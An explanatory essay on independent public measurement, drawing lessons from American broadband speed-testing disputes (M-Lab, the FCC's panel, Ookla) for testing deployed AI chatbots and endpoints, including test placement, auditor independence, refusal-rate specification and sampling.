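# Independent public measurement of deployed AI systems: lessons from broadband disputes

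## Who measures broadband and AI services, and why their results differ

Independent public measurement means that someone other than the seller tests a commercial service as customers receive it and publishes the findings. American home internet has been measured this way since 2009. Most of the numbers came from an open platform for researchers, the US telecommunications regulator (the Federal Communications Commission, or FCC), and the companies that sell the connections. The results often differed, even though they described the same networks. AI products now pose a similar problem. Many people rely on chatbots and coding assistants, and much of what they know about how well these products work comes from the sellers.

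### How a film reaches a home

When someone presses play on a film, the device sends a request over the household's Wi-Fi to a router, which passes it to the access provider, the company that sells internet service to the household. The access provider usually has to pass the request to another network through an interconnection, which means both the point where two networks exchange traffic and the business arrangement for doing so. The other network may belong to the streaming company or to a transit provider, which carries traffic over long distances between other networks. The film comes back along a similar chain as a stream of small packets of data. Popular films often take a shorter route because streaming companies keep copies on servers close to the viewer. A web page travels the same way, except that its parts may come from many companies' servers at once.

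Throughput, which advertisements call speed, is the amount of data transferred per second. It is usually measured in megabits per second (Mbps). With a "100/20" plan, the provider promises 100 Mbps for downloads and 20 for uploads. Latency is the time a packet takes to reach its destination, though most tests time the round trip. Packet loss is the share of packets that never arrive. Streaming a film depends mostly on throughput because the player can store some seconds of video in advance. A video call can't do that, so latency and packet loss quickly degrade it.

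Congestion and throttling look the same to someone watching a blurry video, but they have different causes. Congestion happens when more traffic arrives at a link than it can carry. Packets queue, so latency rises. If the queue fills, the equipment discards packets, and the sending computers respond by sending data more slowly. Throttling happens when a company deliberately slows some traffic because of its type, source or destination.

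Suppose a household with a plan advertised at 100 Mbps streams a film at nine in the evening. Its access line carries the full 100 Mbps, but the film arrives at only 8 Mbps because the interconnection on its route is congested. A test from the router to a nearby server over a clear route measures 100 Mbps, while a test across the congested interconnection measures 8 Mbps. Both results and the advertised speed are correct, but only the second test reflects the speed at which the film arrives.

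### Three sets of broadband numbers

Measurement Lab, or M-Lab, is an open consortium. Google, the New America Foundation's Open Technology Institute and the PlanetLab Consortium, which ran a shared network of research computers, launched it with academic researchers on 28 January 2009, according to Internet2's *New Measurement Lab Provides Open Facilities For Network Researchers* (2009). M-Lab traces its origin to conversations that Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, began in 2008 with researchers who lacked well-connected servers to test against and had trouble sharing large datasets. The digital-rights group EFF, an early supporter, welcomed the launch as good news for academics and activists who wanted a record of how providers manage their networks. M-Lab wanted to see what happens between networks as well as inside them. Its servers sit in transit networks, so that a test from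 a home crosses at least one link between two networks, as Gill, Diot and colleagues explain in *M-Lab*. Anyone can run its main speed test. In November 2021, people ran it about 2.9 million times a day, roughly 90% of the time through Google's speed test page.

The FCC started its Measuring Broadband America programme in late 2010 to find out whether customers got the speeds advertised to them. Congress had told the agency in 2008 to inform the public better about measured performance. Companies such as Ookla already published speeds but did not disclose their methods or sampling, according to *Measuring Broadband America*, a retrospective by Burger, Krishnaswamy and Schulzrinne, one of whom was from the FCC. The agency hired the British firm SamKnows to run the programme. SamKnows sent measuring devices to a panel, a chosen set of households measured repeatedly. Each device waits until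 nobody at home is using the line, then exchanges test traffic with a server as close as possible to the edge of the provider's network. This is meant to hold the access provider responsible only for faults it controls.

By this measure, the networks looked good, and they looked better over time. Across all the providers in the programme, measured download speed averaged 82% of the advertised speed in the 2011 analysis and 96–97% in the February 2013 report. In the FCC's *Thirteenth Measuring Broadband America Fixed Broadband Report*, which used data from autumn 2022, eight of twelve combinations of provider and technology met or beat their advertised speed at peak hours, and the other four reached 86–90%. Providers joined voluntarily and some left, so the series doesn't track a fixed set of companies. The in-home tests ran from 2011 to 2023, according to RCR Wireless' *Regular network performance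 testing will be key to reinforce state broadband programs*. *Where Has the Time Gone?* (Schnitzer, Reed and Gandhi, 2024) describes the programme as "recently paused".

Providers give their own numbers in advertisements, to sell plans, and in self-reports (whatever a provider publishes or files about its own service), to satisfy the regulator. For years, every company with its own lines filed Form 477 with the FCC twice a year, reporting where it offered service and how many subscribers it had. Newer filings cover individual locations. These filings record what a provider offers, which can differ from what customers receive. FCC rules let providers file the speed they market, as the consultant's blog post POTs and PANs' *The FCC 2024 Broadband Report* points out. Such filings still carry a lot of weight. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Pleased With Pace of Broadband Deployments* (2026) reports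 that in August 2026 the FCC found that 96.9% of Americans had access to terrestrial service of at least 100/20 Mbps. POTs and PANs' *The 2026 FCC Broadband Report* (2026) doubts this figure, arguing that some providers file exactly 100/20 and deliver less. That is one consultant's judgement, but the in-home panel that could have tested part of it had stopped reporting by then.

The FCC has published two kinds of data, one from devices in homes and one from forms filed by companies, and neither measures what M-Lab sets out to measure. Each group also has a fair criticism of the others' methods. Burger and colleagues argue that tests started by users typically make the access network look significantly worse than it is, because weak Wi-Fi lowers the results and because people tend to test when something is already wrong. Gill and colleagues concede the second point about their own data, and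 add that M-Lab's test routes can be longer than the routes to popular content. Critics of the FCC's devices reply that a test on an idle line misses what a busy household experiences. Rankings can also differ for reasons that have little to do with the network itself. *Two State Broadband Rankings Tell Different Stories* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that access to lower-priced plans explained part of the difference between two lists of the best-connected American states in October 2026.

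### What an AI provider serves

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, set during training, together with the software that uses them to turn an input into an output. Most people use a model only as part of a deployed AI system, which also includes its instructions, filters, tools and hosting.

When a user types a question into a chatbot, the provider's software puts hidden instructions in front of it on how the model should behave. A filter, often a smaller model, may check the question and block it. Routing software may then choose which version of the model will answer, perhaps a cheap one for an easy question and a slower one for a hard question. That version may use tools, for instance to search the web or run code. A second filter may check the answer before the user sees it. All this happens on the computers of a host, which may be the developer or a cloud company, and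 some hosts run a compressed copy of the model to save money. Businesses reach the same model through an endpoint, an address where their software sends requests and gets answers. One model may have many endpoints, each with its own instructions, filters and host.

A company can change any of these parts without renaming the product. An unannounced change is a silent update. For example, a laboratory might test a model in January, without a search tool, and find that it reliably refuses to recommend drug doses. If the company adds web search and rewrites the hidden instructions in April, the laboratory's result still holds for the January configuration, but nobody has yet tested the new one.

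Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that assessments normally go out of date, because changes to the model, the surrounding software and users' habits can make an accurate one misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews with new reviews after major releases or incidents, and with automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Testing before release is still useful, and the paper cites cases in which government testers found safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. But such a test describes the system only as it was at the time, whereas the FCC's devices ran their tests every day of the year.

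### Who measures AI

Academic auditors most closely resemble the researchers behind M-Lab. They send test prompts to a public product or a paid endpoint and publish the responses, usually to answer a research question, such as whether a system treats groups of users differently. Public trackers resemble the speed-test sites. They repeat a fixed set of tests on many systems, or collect users' votes on competing answers, and post the scores so that buyers can compare systems.

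Governments have set up institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in AI systems. These institutes are only loosely comparable to the FCC, because their best-known work happens before release and depends on access that developers grant, whereas the FCC measured a service that people were already paying for.

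Contracted evaluators are outside organisations that test a system under an agreement with its developer, often with access that the public lacks. Broadband has no close equivalent, though SamKnows did comparable technical work under contract to the regulator. Finally, developers test their own models to inform release decisions and publish selected results in "system cards", documents that accompany a new model. These are self-reports, like a broadband provider's filings.

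### What "independent" and "public" mean

Independence is relative to a particular party. A measurer is independent of a company if the company doesn't fund it, can't cut off the access it needs for the measurement, and can't block or edit what it publishes. A measurer can easily meet one of these conditions but not another.

M-Lab meets all three criteria with respect to access providers, but not with respect to Google. Google helped to found M-Lab and employs four of the five authors listed on the overview by Gill and colleagues. Its video traffic also crosses the interconnections that access providers and content companies have fought over. *Measurement to inform policy*, by Scott Jordan of the University of California, Irvine, marks content and transit companies as "not independent" on questions of interconnection, and access providers as not independent on questions of speed. It also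 notes that access providers pay the commercial speed-test companies.

The FCC had public money and its own right to publish, but it still needed broadband providers to confirm which plan each volunteer had bought. Providers could leave the program at any time, and some of the larger ones did because they were unhappy with how the reports portrayed them. A contractor's position can also change. SamKnows, the FCC's contractor, now belongs to Cisco, which sells equipment to network operators.

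Measurers with closer access to the evidence tend to be less independent. *Challenges in Measuring the Internet for the Public Interest* (claffy and Clark, 2022) observes that outsiders who probe a network from its edge can only infer what happens inside. The operator can see inside but has an interest in what gets reported, and a researcher who gets the operator's data under a special agreement may need the firm's approval to report the findings. The same trade-off is stronger in AI. An auditor with an ordinary account can't see the hidden instructions or the routing. A contracted evaluator may see both, but Brundage and colleagues say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work, under contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. Several of the co-authors work at organisations that carry out these assessments, including METR and Apollo Research.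 They know the contracts first-hand, but would also gain from the larger auditing industry that the paper recommends.

"Public" can likewise refer to the results, the data or the method. M-Lab makes all three public. The FCC published its results and raw data and described its methods in a technical appendix, but the test code, once open, later became unavailable. The FCC also withheld the subscriber numbers it used to weight each provider's average, to protect the companies' commercial interests and keep them in the programme. Outsiders could therefore download the measurements but not reproduce the chart that ranked the providers. AI developers' reports often make only the results public, and they seldom describe the test conditions in enough detail for anyone to repeat the test.

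### Timeline of the broadband disputes

- 2008: Congress passes the Broadband Data Improvement Act, and Cerf begins the talks that lead to M-Lab.
- January 2009: M-Lab opens.
- Late 2010: The FCC starts Measuring Broadband America, with SamKnows as contractor.
- August 2011: The FCC publishes the programme's first report.
- 2012: Providers, the FCC and M-Lab's backers dispute whose servers should receive the official tests.
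- October 2014: M-Lab publishes a study that links slow service to particular interconnections.
- February 2017: New York's attorney general sues over Time Warner Cable's speed claims and its conduct in the FCC's tests.
- March 2020: Congress passes the Broadband DATA Act, which moves providers' filings from census blocks to single locations.
- 2023: The FCC's in-home testing stops.
- 9 August 2024: The FCC posts the thirteenth report, on data from autumn 2022.
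- October 2025: The FCC's *Empowering Broadband Consumers Through Transparency* (2025) proposes to drop six requirements for consumer broadband labels.
- 20 May 2026: The FCC eases providers' duties in the collection of availability data.
- 14 August 2026: The FCC declares broadband deployment reasonable and timely, reversing its 2024 finding.
- October 2026: Vermont opens its own speed test and results map with Ookla, as Community Networks' *Test Your Speed, and Test It Often* reports.

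## Choosing what to measure and at which point in the service

In 2011 the FCC's consumer website offered two speed tests, one by Ookla and one by M-Lab. Turner (2011) noted in *Measuring Broadband Speed* that the two often disagreed widely, with Ookla giving the larger number. The *NSF Broadband Research 2020 Report* (2021) reported that common consumer tests could still differ by a factor of two in the same household at nearly the same time. Some of this disagreement was error, but much of it arose because the tests measured different quantities that were all called "speed".

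### Three ways to build a speed test

Most popular speed tests work by flooding, in which the user's device and a server exchange as much data as they can for several seconds and the software converts the amount into a rate. The data travels by TCP, the set of rules that most internet software uses to deliver data reliably. A TCP sender starts slowly, speeds up until it detects congestion, backs off, and speeds up again. The device and server can open several TCP connections at once over one household line. The test's designer therefore has to decide how many connections to open, how long to run them, whether to count the slow start, and where to put the server.

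The FCC's measuring device connects to the home router by cable, so the household's Wi-Fi doesn't affect the result. The family's other equipment connects through the device, so it can wait to run tests until the line is idle. Burger and colleagues defend this practice, arguing that a test on a busy line would measure only the capacity the family wasn't using, which changes from minute to minute for reasons outside the provider's control. The device originally tested with three TCP connections for 30 seconds, and later with eight for 10 seconds.

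The FCC's design doesn't completely isolate the access network. The figures in its reports come from servers just outside the provider's network, so test traffic can cross one transit network and two interconnections. Some providers also run a test server inside their own network. The FCC leaves results from these inside servers out of its reports but includes them in the raw data, where researchers can compare them with results from the outside servers.

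M-Lab's Network Diagnostic Tool (NDT) opens one TCP connection to a server outside the access provider's network and averages the speed over the whole transfer, including slow start. Boothe and Bullen (2019), in *How fast is my Internet*, defend the single connection because it measures how fast one file arrives and is sensitive to stray packet loss. If one of eight connections slows down, the other seven can compensate and hide the fault. Someone who runs a test because the internet feels slow presumably wants to see the fault. On server placement, M-Lab argues that a fast result inside the provider's network reveals little about the route to everything else. Constantine similarly argues, in a testing method for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, that a provider that guarantees capacity only on the access portion can't guarantee performance over the whole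 route.

Ookla lets any network host a server, and the user's software picks a nearby one that responds quickly, which sometimes belongs to the user's own provider. *Measuring Internet Speed* (Feamster and Livingood, 2019) gives an example from Princeton, New Jersey. Ookla's test chose a server 21 miles away run by Comcast, the user's provider, while a web version of NDT mistakenly placed the user in Philadelphia and ran the test to New York City, more than 50 miles from Princeton. The paper also makes the best case for testing with parallel connections to a nearby server, as Ookla does. Web browsers open as many as six connections to a single server, and content companies increasingly keep copies of their material near users, so such a test resembles a lot of ordinary use. Livingood worked for Comcast, which has an interest in tests that give higher numbers, but anyone can check how many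 connections a browser opens.

But a test to a server inside the provider's network can't detect a congested interconnection like the one that slowed the household's film stream to 8 Mbps.

| | FCC's devices | M-Lab's NDT7 (latest version) | Ookla's Speedtest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what starts the test | A schedule, if the line is idle | Usually the user | Usually the user |
| TCP connections | Eight (three at first) | One | One to eight, adjusted during the test |
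| Duration | 10 seconds (30 at first) | About 10 seconds | About 3.5 to 16 seconds in laboratory tests |
| Server | Just outside the provider's network | Outside it, mostly in transit networks | Nearby, sometimes inside it |
| Slow start | Left out | Counted | Mostly left out, by discarding low readings |
| Question it answers best | How much can the access line carry? | How fast would one download arrive from outside? | How much can the line carry to a nearby server? |

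### One line, two correct speeds

A standard approximation shows how far apart two sound tests can be. For older versions of TCP, which treat packet loss as the sign of congestion, one connection gets roughly

throughput ≈ (segment size / round-trip time) × 1.22 / √loss

where segment size is the amount of data in each packet and loss is written as a fraction.

On a 300 Mbps line with 1,460-byte segments (11,680 bits), a round trip of 40 milliseconds, and a loss rate of 0.01%, or one packet in 10,000, a single connection gets about 36 Mbps. The sender limits how many packets are in flight, adding about one per round trip and halving the number when it detects a loss. At this loss rate the number climbs from about 82 to 163, drops back, and averages 122 (1.22 / √0.0001), so 122 packets arrive every 0.04 seconds. Eight such connections together get about 285 Mbps, provided that the losses are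 random and the extra traffic doesn't cause more of them. A customer should use the single-connection figure to estimate how long one large file will take, and the eight-connection figure to judge whether the provider has supplied a 300 Mbps line.

Distance has a similar effect. With a 10-millisecond round trip, one connection on this line would get about 142 Mbps. Turner reported a round trip of 98 milliseconds from Boston to M-Lab's nearest server, in Atlanta, and 24 milliseconds to an Ookla server in Boston. By the formula, the shorter route alone makes a connection four times as fast.

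Older computers added another limit, the receive window, the amount of data a receiver will accept before acknowledging any. Throughput can't exceed the window divided by the round-trip time. A 64-kilobyte window and a 40-millisecond round trip limit one connection to about 13 Mbps, however fast the line is.

Newer tests use congestion control that doesn't follow the loss formula. NDT7, for example, uses BBR, which responds to changes in latency instead of loss. MacMillan, Mangla and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of Ookla Speedtest and Measurement Labs Network Diagnostic Test*, ran both tools with BBR on a 100 Mbps laboratory link and introduced random loss of up to 5%. The download results changed by at most 0.3% for Ookla and 2% for NDT7, so the formula, though a good guide to the early disputes, is a poor guide to download tests run today. Uploads from a computer using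 CUBIC, a loss-based method that is still the default on Windows, Mac and Linux, lost much of their accuracy once loss reached 2%.

The length of the test can also affect the result. Some cable companies used to give each transfer a burst of extra speed. In an example from the FCC's early account of its methods, a customer on a 6 Mbps plan might get 18 Mbps for the first 10 megabytes, which would take about four and a half seconds. A ten-second test would average about 11 Mbps, a thirty-second test would average about 8, and a test that skipped the burst would measure 6. Cable companies have largely dropped such bursts, but *Characterizing the Impact of Active Queue Management on Speed Test Measurements* (2025) found that results can still vary a lot during a test, depending on how network equipment manages its queues. The study recommends publishing more than a single average.

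### What happened when researchers compared the tools

In *Understanding Broadband Speed Measurements* (2010), Bauer, Clark and Lehr concluded that many testing methods were unsuitable for judging a broadband network. They reviewed 400,000 NDT tests. According to Turner, 38% of these never filled the access link, so they couldn't have measured its capacity. Another tool, a popular speed test, had been pairing Bauer's computer in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with a server in New York. One afternoon that server was overloaded and redirected the test to Amsterdam, and the measured speed fell sharply.

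The study came out a few months after the FCC announced in its March 2010 National Broadband Plan that American households got about 40–50% of their advertised speeds. According to MIT News, the analysts behind that figure didn't know which plan each household had bought, so they inferred it from the fastest speed they had measured. Cheaper plans sometimes ran faster than advertised, so a household with excellent service on a cheap plan could look like one with terrible service on an expensive plan. Telecom companies helped fund the MIT group, which is a reason for some caution, but the FCC's own first tests, in homes whose plans it had confirmed, gave a far higher average of 82%.

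In *The State of TCP*, Bauer later looked for lines on which both NDT and the SamKnows test had run, and found 175 internet addresses that qualified in March 2011. Bauer used the SamKnows reading at ten seconds to match NDT's duration. NDT still gave lower speeds, and 34% of NDT tests never sent enough data to produce any sign of congestion. The comparison included only 293 NDT tests, against 33,500 SamKnows tests. People had chosen when to run most of the NDT tests, perhaps over bad Wi-Fi, so the number of connections each test used can't explain the whole gap in speeds.

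Feamster and Livingood ran the two consumer tests in succession on one 200 Mbps Comcast line. NDT consistently gave lower speeds, and they recommended retiring it as a speed test. They argued that a single connection can't use the full capacity of a fast line and that NDT couldn't reliably measure speeds of 100 Mbps or more. Their argument was reasonable for the older tool but doesn't hold for NDT7. Feamster, MacMillan and other researchers later found that NDT7 could use about 95% of a link's capacity at up to 2 Gbps with one connection, as long as latency and loss were low.

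MacMillan and colleagues also ran the most careful field comparison. They connected small computers to the routers of 126 households in a large American city and ran the two tests back to back more than 80,000 times between November 2021 and August 2022. In most pairs, Ookla's figure was higher by no more than 5%. (For the median household, the share of such pairs is 73.8% in the paper's summary and 91.3% in its detailed results, but the typical gap is small in both.) The average difference was statistically significant in 111 of 135 sets of household download results, but it was within 5% in 75 of those 111. So most of the old dispute over the tests disappears with modern software, a cable instead of Wi-Fi, and a server in the same city.

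Ookla's speed test and M-Lab's NDT7 can give very different results under harder conditions. On the laboratory's 100 Mbps link with a round trip of 500 milliseconds, Ookla reported 87 Mbps and NDT7 reported 31. Ookla's software had opened more connections, run for longer and discarded its slow readings. Long round trips are rare in the United States, where 1.5% of NDT7 tests in April 2022 had one above 200 milliseconds, but the share in Brazil was 11.5%. When another download was already using the link, NDT7 usually reported about half the capacity, its fair share, while Ookla reported up to 90%. In home testing, evening results differed significantly from those at other times in 37 of 91 households by NDT7 and 21 by Ookla. The two tests may have differed in the evening because routes to M-Lab's servers were busier or because Ookla's method is more aggressive, but this experiment couldn't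 separate the two causes.

The researchers found that a version of NDT7 overstated slow uploads by as much as 34%, and M-Lab fixed the error after they reported it. They also found that some of Ookla's servers gave systematically low results. For a fifth of households, the median download speeds from the best and worst servers differed by at least a tenth of the household's usual top speed. The researchers could trace the NDT7 error to a particular calculation because M-Lab's code is open. Ookla doesn't publish its current method for sampling speeds, so they had to infer parts of it from network traffic.

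### From a typical speed to a dependable one

After choosing a tool, the measurer must decide how to summarise its results. The FCC's headline figure is based on a median, so half the households in a plan do better and half do worse. A median was adequate for web pages, but a streamed film stops whenever throughput stays too low for too long. The FCC therefore added measures of consistency to its reports in 2014. The best known is the "80/80" speed, the minimum speed that at least 80% of panelists got at least 80% of the time during peak hours, 7 p.m. to 11 p.m.

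Suppose five households have 100 Mbps plans, and the speeds they each meet or beat in 80% of their evening measurements are 102, 101, 98, 90 and 60 Mbps. Four of the five households, or 80%, reach at least 90 Mbps, so the 80/80 speed is 90 Mbps. It would still be 90 if the worst household's figure were 5 Mbps instead of 60. Even a household that counts towards the 80% could have a slow connection for 48 minutes of every four-hour evening.

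The two summaries can differ widely for the same provider. In the FCC's *Twelfth Measuring Broadband America Fixed Broadband Report*, Cincinnati Bell's fiber service had a median speed of at least 90% of the advertised speed, but its 80/80 speed was 60%. In the thirteenth report, eight of the twelve services met their advertised speeds when judged by the median, but only six did by the 80/80 measure. For DSL, which uses telephone lines, the 80/80 figures were between 63% and 72%.

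The thirteenth report also added latency under load, which the device measures while its own test traffic saturates the line. This partly addresses the complaint that idle-only tests miss what a busy household experiences. Median idle latency ranged from 7 to 34 milliseconds across providers, and latency under download traffic was generally much higher, especially on DSL. A provider could do well on throughput and still leave a customer with stuttering video calls when someone else started a large download. The FCC withheld the providers' names for this measure because it hadn't announced it before testing began.

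### Four places to test an AI system

An outsider can test an AI system at four points, and each includes different parts of what the user gets.

If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), a researcher can run the model on their own computers. This gives the most control, because the researcher can fix every setting, repeat the test years later, and be sure that nobody has changed the model. But the test leaves out the provider's hidden instructions, filters and tools, and many leading commercial models can't be tested this way.

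A developer endpoint adds the company's own hosting and any filters it applies to business customers. Testers can send thousands of prompts cheaply and can usually choose the model version. But they write their own instructions, so they aren't testing the chatbot the company offers to the public. A third-party host runs published weights on its own machines, perhaps with compression or different default settings. For a business that buys from that host, the host's endpoint is the right place to test, regardless of how the original weights perform.

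The consumer app comes closest to what most people use, because it includes every part of the deployed system. But testers can control very little of it and may not be able to tell which model answered. An app result is therefore good evidence of how the product behaved that day but weak evidence of why.

Results depend on where in the service a model is measured. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and found that 11 produced a different distribution of answers. In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ran a mathematics exam on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b through several hosts. Many hosts scored about 93%, but Microsoft's Azure scored 80%. Each result is a correct measurement of something a customer could buy, but an Azure customer could not learn what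 to expect from the best score or the average.

The gap between endpoint and app has already caused a dispute much like the ones in broadband. In early 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between journalists and academics, queried five models through developer endpoints and asked election officials and other experts to rate the answers about voting. The experts judged about half of the answers inaccurate. Meta objected that the public doesn't use its model through a developer endpoint. The objection was fair about Meta's own chatbot, but it didn't excuse inaccurate answers from the endpoint, which other companies could use to build products for voters.

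A test run through the app can still miss failures that depend on how people use it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave medical scenarios directly to three models, which identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public using the same models for the same scenarios identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using other sources. People left out details or didn't take up the model's suggestions. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting missing details from users, but a test with complete, well-written prompts can't detect this kind of failure at any of the four points.

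A score measured at the developer endpoint sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the score in the app. A search tool can make the app more accurate than the model alone, and a filter can make it refuse questions that the model would have answered well. Broadband differs because a route is only as fast as its slowest link, so a test of the access line gives an upper limit on the speed of the whole route.

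### Specifying one quantity in full

Reporting that a chatbot refuses 5% of ordinary medical questions is about as uninformative as reporting that the internet runs at 36 Mbps. The following specification for measuring the refusal rate is invented, but it includes the detail another team would need to repeat the test.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Product | The provider's free chatbot, used through its website |
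| Version | The model name on the page, with the date and time of every reply, because the provider may make silent updates |
| Account type | New free adult accounts, with memory and personalisation off |
| Place | Home internet connections in Ohio; questions in English |
| Settings | The website's defaults, including web search; a new conversation for each question; no added instructions |
| Prompts | 500 questions drawn at random from a published collection of patients' questions about symptoms, medicines and test results, after two clinicians remove any that a pharmacist wouldn't answer for a stranger |
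| Repetitions | Five per question, at different hours over two weeks, for 2,500 replies in all |
| Scoring rule | A refusal is a reply that gives none of the information requested, including a bare "see a doctor". A partial answer counts as an answer, and so does an answer with a referral. Technical failures go in a separate count |
| Scorer error | An AI model scores every reply. The team first tests this scorer on 400 other replies, half of them refusals, that two clinicians have scored independently, and publishes its error rates and how often the clinicians disagreed |

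The last row can change the answer considerably. Suppose the scorer catches 90% of real refusals and wrongly marks 2% of real answers as refusals. If it marks 6% of the 2,500 replies, the best estimate of the true share is (6 − 2) / (90 − 2), or about 4.5%. If the provider's true share were only 1%, the same scorer would mark about 2.9%, nearly three times the true share, and more than two-thirds of the marked replies would be false alarms. The correction assumes that the scorer makes errors at the same rates on the new replies as on the 400, which the team should check by hand on a sample.

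Repeating each question matters for a reason similar to the one behind the 80/80 speed. A 10% refusal rate could mean that the chatbot always refuses 50 of the 500 questions, or that it refuses every question one time in ten. In the second case users can ask again, but in the first, anyone who asks one of those 50 questions never gets an answer. The team should therefore publish both the overall refusal rate and the number of questions that the chatbot refused in at least four of five attempts.

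Even with all this written down, measuring an AI system requires judgement that measuring throughput doesn't. Throughput has a physical unit, so MacMillan and colleagues could set a laboratory link to 100 Mbps and check each tool against that known value. No comparable reference exists for "ordinary" or "refused". Two clinicians may disagree about whether a vague answer contains the information requested, and the team can report that disagreement but can't settle it with a better instrument.

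Repeated runs also vary for different reasons. Speed test results differ mostly because conditions on the network or in the test itself have changed. A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt even when nothing has changed, because the software usually chooses its words partly at random. A lower refusal rate can also be worse for the customer, whereas more throughput never is. For example, the parent of a feverish child might ask about the maximum dose of a painkiller, which is an ordinary question. If the same question follows a message about suicide, a chatbot that simply answers it has failed, but its measured refusal rate would improve.

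## Choosing who takes the measurements and how many are needed

A team that runs every test from one office on one account may learn little about what other customers get, even if it has a complete specification for measuring refusals. Broadband measurers dealt with this in two ways. The FCC recruited a few thousand households and checked which internet service each had bought. Ookla and M-Lab let anyone run a test and received millions of results.

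### The FCC's panel

The FCC began recruiting in May 2010 and drew more than 175,000 volunteers. SamKnows chose among them to fill quotas for provider, technology, region and service tier (a plan with a particular advertised speed). Where a quota fell short, the provider emailed a random selection of its customers to ask for volunteers.

SamKnows couldn't rely on volunteers to say which plan they had. In the first panel, in 2011, 4% of them named the wrong provider. Providers checked 81% of the panelists against their own records and found that 9% of those belonged in a different tier. Only 51% of panelists had named their tier correctly, according to the FCC's first report, though some may have changed plans while waiting for the device. The average customer probably knows less, since these people were interested enough to volunteer. The checks also had to be repeated. The FCC found that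 1,018 of the 3,455 panelists who took part in both 2021 and 2022 had moved to a faster tier within the year, either because they had upgraded or because the provider had raised the speed of their plan.

These checks left far fewer usable devices than the FCC had paid for. In 2021 it had 5,951 devices deployed and used 2,488 for the corresponding report, according to Burger and colleagues. The FCC's *Technical Appendix to the Thirteenth MBA Report* explains the losses in autumn 2022, when 4,392 devices sent enough data and the report used 2,025. Of the 2,367 excluded, more than half were on plans outside the study, 545 were too old to test the household's full speed, and 345 had too little data on the chosen days. The rest had faulty set-ups or plans that nobody could confirm.

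The FCC aimed for at least 45 devices per speed tier. With about 50, the sampling error was typically within 4% either way, according to the FCC's *Consumer Fixed Broadband Services Testing and Measurement* (2017). A sample this small is enough only because households on the same plan get similar speeds (the 4% error implies a standard deviation of about 14% of the average). Yes-or-no outcomes need far larger samples. If a chatbot refuses 10% of questions, a sample of 50 answers would leave an error of about 8 percentage points either way, nearly as large as the rate itself. By the thirteenth report, the panel had too few devices even to measure speeds in some popular tiers, and five of Comcast's eight download tiers had fewer devices than the target.

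The 4% applies only to a tier's national average. In many tiers, a single device represented a whole state. Across all tiers and providers, the 2,025 devices included only one each in Vermont and South Dakota, and none in Alaska, Hawaii, North Dakota or the District of Columbia. California had 12.8% of the country's broadband subscribers but 4.9% of the devices, while Ohio had 3.5% of the subscribers and 9.7% of the devices.

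The FCC argued in 2017 that its volunteers were unlikely to differ from a random sample, because the quotas controlled for region and service tier and the devices ran tests without any help from the household. The automatic testing is a good reason, since an enthusiast can't bias a test that starts by itself. The quotas are a weaker reason, because they divided the country into only four regions, and one provider's network can be congested in one city and clear in the next.

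Some customers had no chance of being selected for the panel. By the time of the retrospective, it included no satellite companies and none of the small wireless providers that serve many rural homes. Small providers may not have thought joining was worth the effort. The FCC also included only each provider's most popular tiers, those that made up the top 80% of its subscribers. The panel's data could therefore support claims about a large provider's popular plan across the country, but not about a county in Vermont.

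### What a crowd adds

A crowdsourced test is one that users start whenever they choose. An extra test costs almost nothing, so samples can be very large. *Stratifying the Digital Divide* (Kalamadi, Srinivasavaradhan and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 170 million Ookla tests from six metropolitan regions in California and Texas, and argues that no system of dedicated measuring devices could feasibly match this scale and geographic detail. This seems right, since the study had 12.8 million tests from the Los Angeles region for 2025 alone, whereas the FCC's last report used 99 devices in all of California. The researchers could therefore compare neighbourhoods, leaving out any with fewer than 20 tests in a year because the results were too unstable.

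A larger sample doesn't remove the biases from weak Wi-Fi and from people testing when something is wrong. A million tests run by people whose video has just frozen give a precise estimate of internet speed at those moments, not of typical speed. The customer's plan is usually unknown too, so a result of 25 Mbps could come from a failing 300 Mbps line or from a 25 Mbps line that works perfectly.

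Kalamadi and colleagues corrected for the uneven spread of tests across neighbourhoods. They compared each neighbourhood's share of the tests with its share of the population, and found overall gaps ranging from 15% in Houston to 55% in Los Angeles. They gave more weight to tests from underrepresented neighbourhoods. For example, if two neighbourhoods have equal populations and average speeds of 200 and 100 Mbps, and the faster one supplies 80% of the tests, the raw average is 180 Mbps and the reweighted average is 150 Mbps. This method can't correct for which households within a neighbourhood ran the tests, or for what prompted them to do so.

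Paul, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Contextualization of Crowdsourced Active Speed Test Measurements*, tried to recover the missing information about plans and Wi-Fi. They took about 1.5 million Ookla and M-Lab tests from four American cities and looked up which plans the main provider in each city sold. Providers offer only a few upload speeds, and upload results vary less from test to test than download results, so the researchers sorted tests by upload speed first and then used download speed to choose among the plans that shared it. The method identified the right upload speed for more than 96% of measurements from 58 of the FCC's devices, whose plans were known.

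In the city studied most closely, the median test over a cable reached 71% of the plan's download speed, and the median test over Wi-Fi reached 28%. About 97% of the tests from Ookla's apps used Wi-Fi. The time of day made little difference. On a 400 Mbps plan, for example, the median iPhone test reached 53% of the plan's speed between midnight and 6 a.m. and 45–46% during the rest of the day. Bad Wi-Fi, rather than the provider, therefore caused many of the slow results in that city.

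The correction also has weaknesses. The FCC's devices connect by cable, so the 96% figure doesn't show how well the method works on Wi-Fi tests, which made up most of the app data. In this city the 25, 100 and 200 Mbps plans also had the same upload speed, so the method could tell them apart only by download speed. If a customer paying for 200 Mbps received 25, the method would probably classify them as a 25 Mbps customer getting full speed, and the data wouldn't show the fault. The researchers found that the method usually assigned a user's repeat tests to the same plan, but it would also do that if the fault persisted.

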